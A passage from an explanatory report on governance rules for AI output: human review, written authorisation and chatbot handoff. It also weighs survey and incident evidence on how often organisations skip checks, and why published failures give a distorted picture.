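| No sensitive or protected data in AI tools without written authorisation | Detect such data before it leaves; give each authorisation an expiry date | Automatic note-takers can collect data that nobody meant to submit |
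| No verbatim use of AI output, and no reliance on it as the only reference or the only basis for a final decision | Name a reviewer, who confirms the check; keep the file open until it contains a source other than AI | The reviewer may confirm a check that never happened |
| A public chatbot must let people reach a person | Offer live chat or contact details | Nobody may be available to answer |
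| Programmers must mark where AI-written code begins and ends | Block code that lacks the markers | Marked code can still contain faults |

The rules in the third row come closest to human review. The ban on verbatim use is the weakest, because a writer can comply by rewording a false statement. It also forces staff to change text that is already correct. Requiring another source is better, because the reviewer has to look beyond the AI's output, and this might have exposed the invented cases in New York. A long consulting report could still pass with one real source and 20 invented ones, so a deployer should require a check of every citation.

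Iowa's policy applies the same rules to a staff notice and a letter about benefits. Risk tiers like the invented hospital's would separate the two. A signed confirmation also needs an occasional test with planted errors, because managers can't tell from the signature alone whether reviewers checked the text.

### How common checking is

In a YouGov survey for the design software company Figma, 27% of more than 1,000 working professionals in Australia and 28% of 200 senior decision-makers said their organisation shares AI-generated work without checking it first. Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* reported the results in November 2026. The decision-makers worked at organisations that have at least 20 employees and actively use generative AI. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for their figure would run from 22% to 35%.

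The question covered work for customers and colleagues together, so some respondents may have been thinking of unchecked meeting notes, which matter much less than an unchecked quote to a customer. The survey also counted the organisations that skip checks without measuring how often they do so. The true share could also be higher, because people may not like to admit skipping checks or may not know about it. Figma sells tools for human designers, so it benefits from concern about careless AI work, although that doesn't make the answers wrong.

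About nine in ten respondents agreed that human judgement is the foundation of customers' trust, but 59% of the decision-makers said that fixing AI output had become one of the most time-consuming parts of their job. Reminding people to check AI output is unlikely to help if they already know that checking matters but lack the time.

Another report from the same month found that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that don't (Hodge, 2026, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*). This comparison can't show that checking would prevent most of those fines.

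Suppose that overstretched teams have a 30% chance of a fine and well-staffed teams a 5% chance, whether or not they check AI output. Suppose also that 180 of 200 teams that skip checks are overstretched, compared with 40 of 200 teams that check. On average, 55 of the teams that skip checks would be fined, compared with 20 of the teams that check. Teams that skip checks would therefore be 2.75 times as likely to be fined, even though checking prevented no fines.

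Regulators often take years to impose a fine, so some of the fines may concern conduct from before a team used AI. A fine can also leave a team with extra work and less time for checks. Researchers could get better evidence by following similar teams over time and counting only fines for errors in AI output. A company could learn more quickly by introducing mandatory checks in a random half of its teams and comparing the errors that get through. It should probably check documents that go to a regulator without waiting for that result.

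### What doesn't become public

The available cases give a distorted picture of how well safeguards work. The deployers in the Singapore pilot volunteered for tests, so they were probably more careful than most. The public seldom hears about it when a reviewer corrects an error such as a wrong dose, so outsiders can count some of the failures but not the errors that reviewers caught.

Most failures that become public are ones that outsiders can find. Rudge could look for a book that didn't exist, and the airline's lawyers could search for the missing cases. But a patient who receives a plausible, incorrect letter usually can't check it against the medical record. Invented citations may therefore be prominent partly because they are easy to prove, while omissions in private letters could be more common and more harmful.

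Bureau of AI's register recorded 315 AI incidents in the year to December 3, 2026, 160 of them in November. AI systems may have failed more often that month, but a sudden rise in press coverage or a change in how the register collects reports could also explain much of the increase. Without the number of outputs released, readers can't tell from the total whether the risk of an error rose or fell.

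Deployers also often have limited evidence of their own. Firms that test and audit AI systems told Pratt, of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that most of their work takes place before release. Clients request monitoring after release less than any other service. A deployer that doesn't pay for monitoring may not know its system's current error rate, even if it has a score from last year's test.

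Publishing results also puts an organisation at a disadvantage. LITRG could compare the results of its tax questions with GDS's 90% figure because GDS had published it. A deployer that keeps its error rate confidential avoids the comparison. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by asking every public body with a chatbot for the same few details, including the number of test cases, the severe errors on each topic and what changed as a result.
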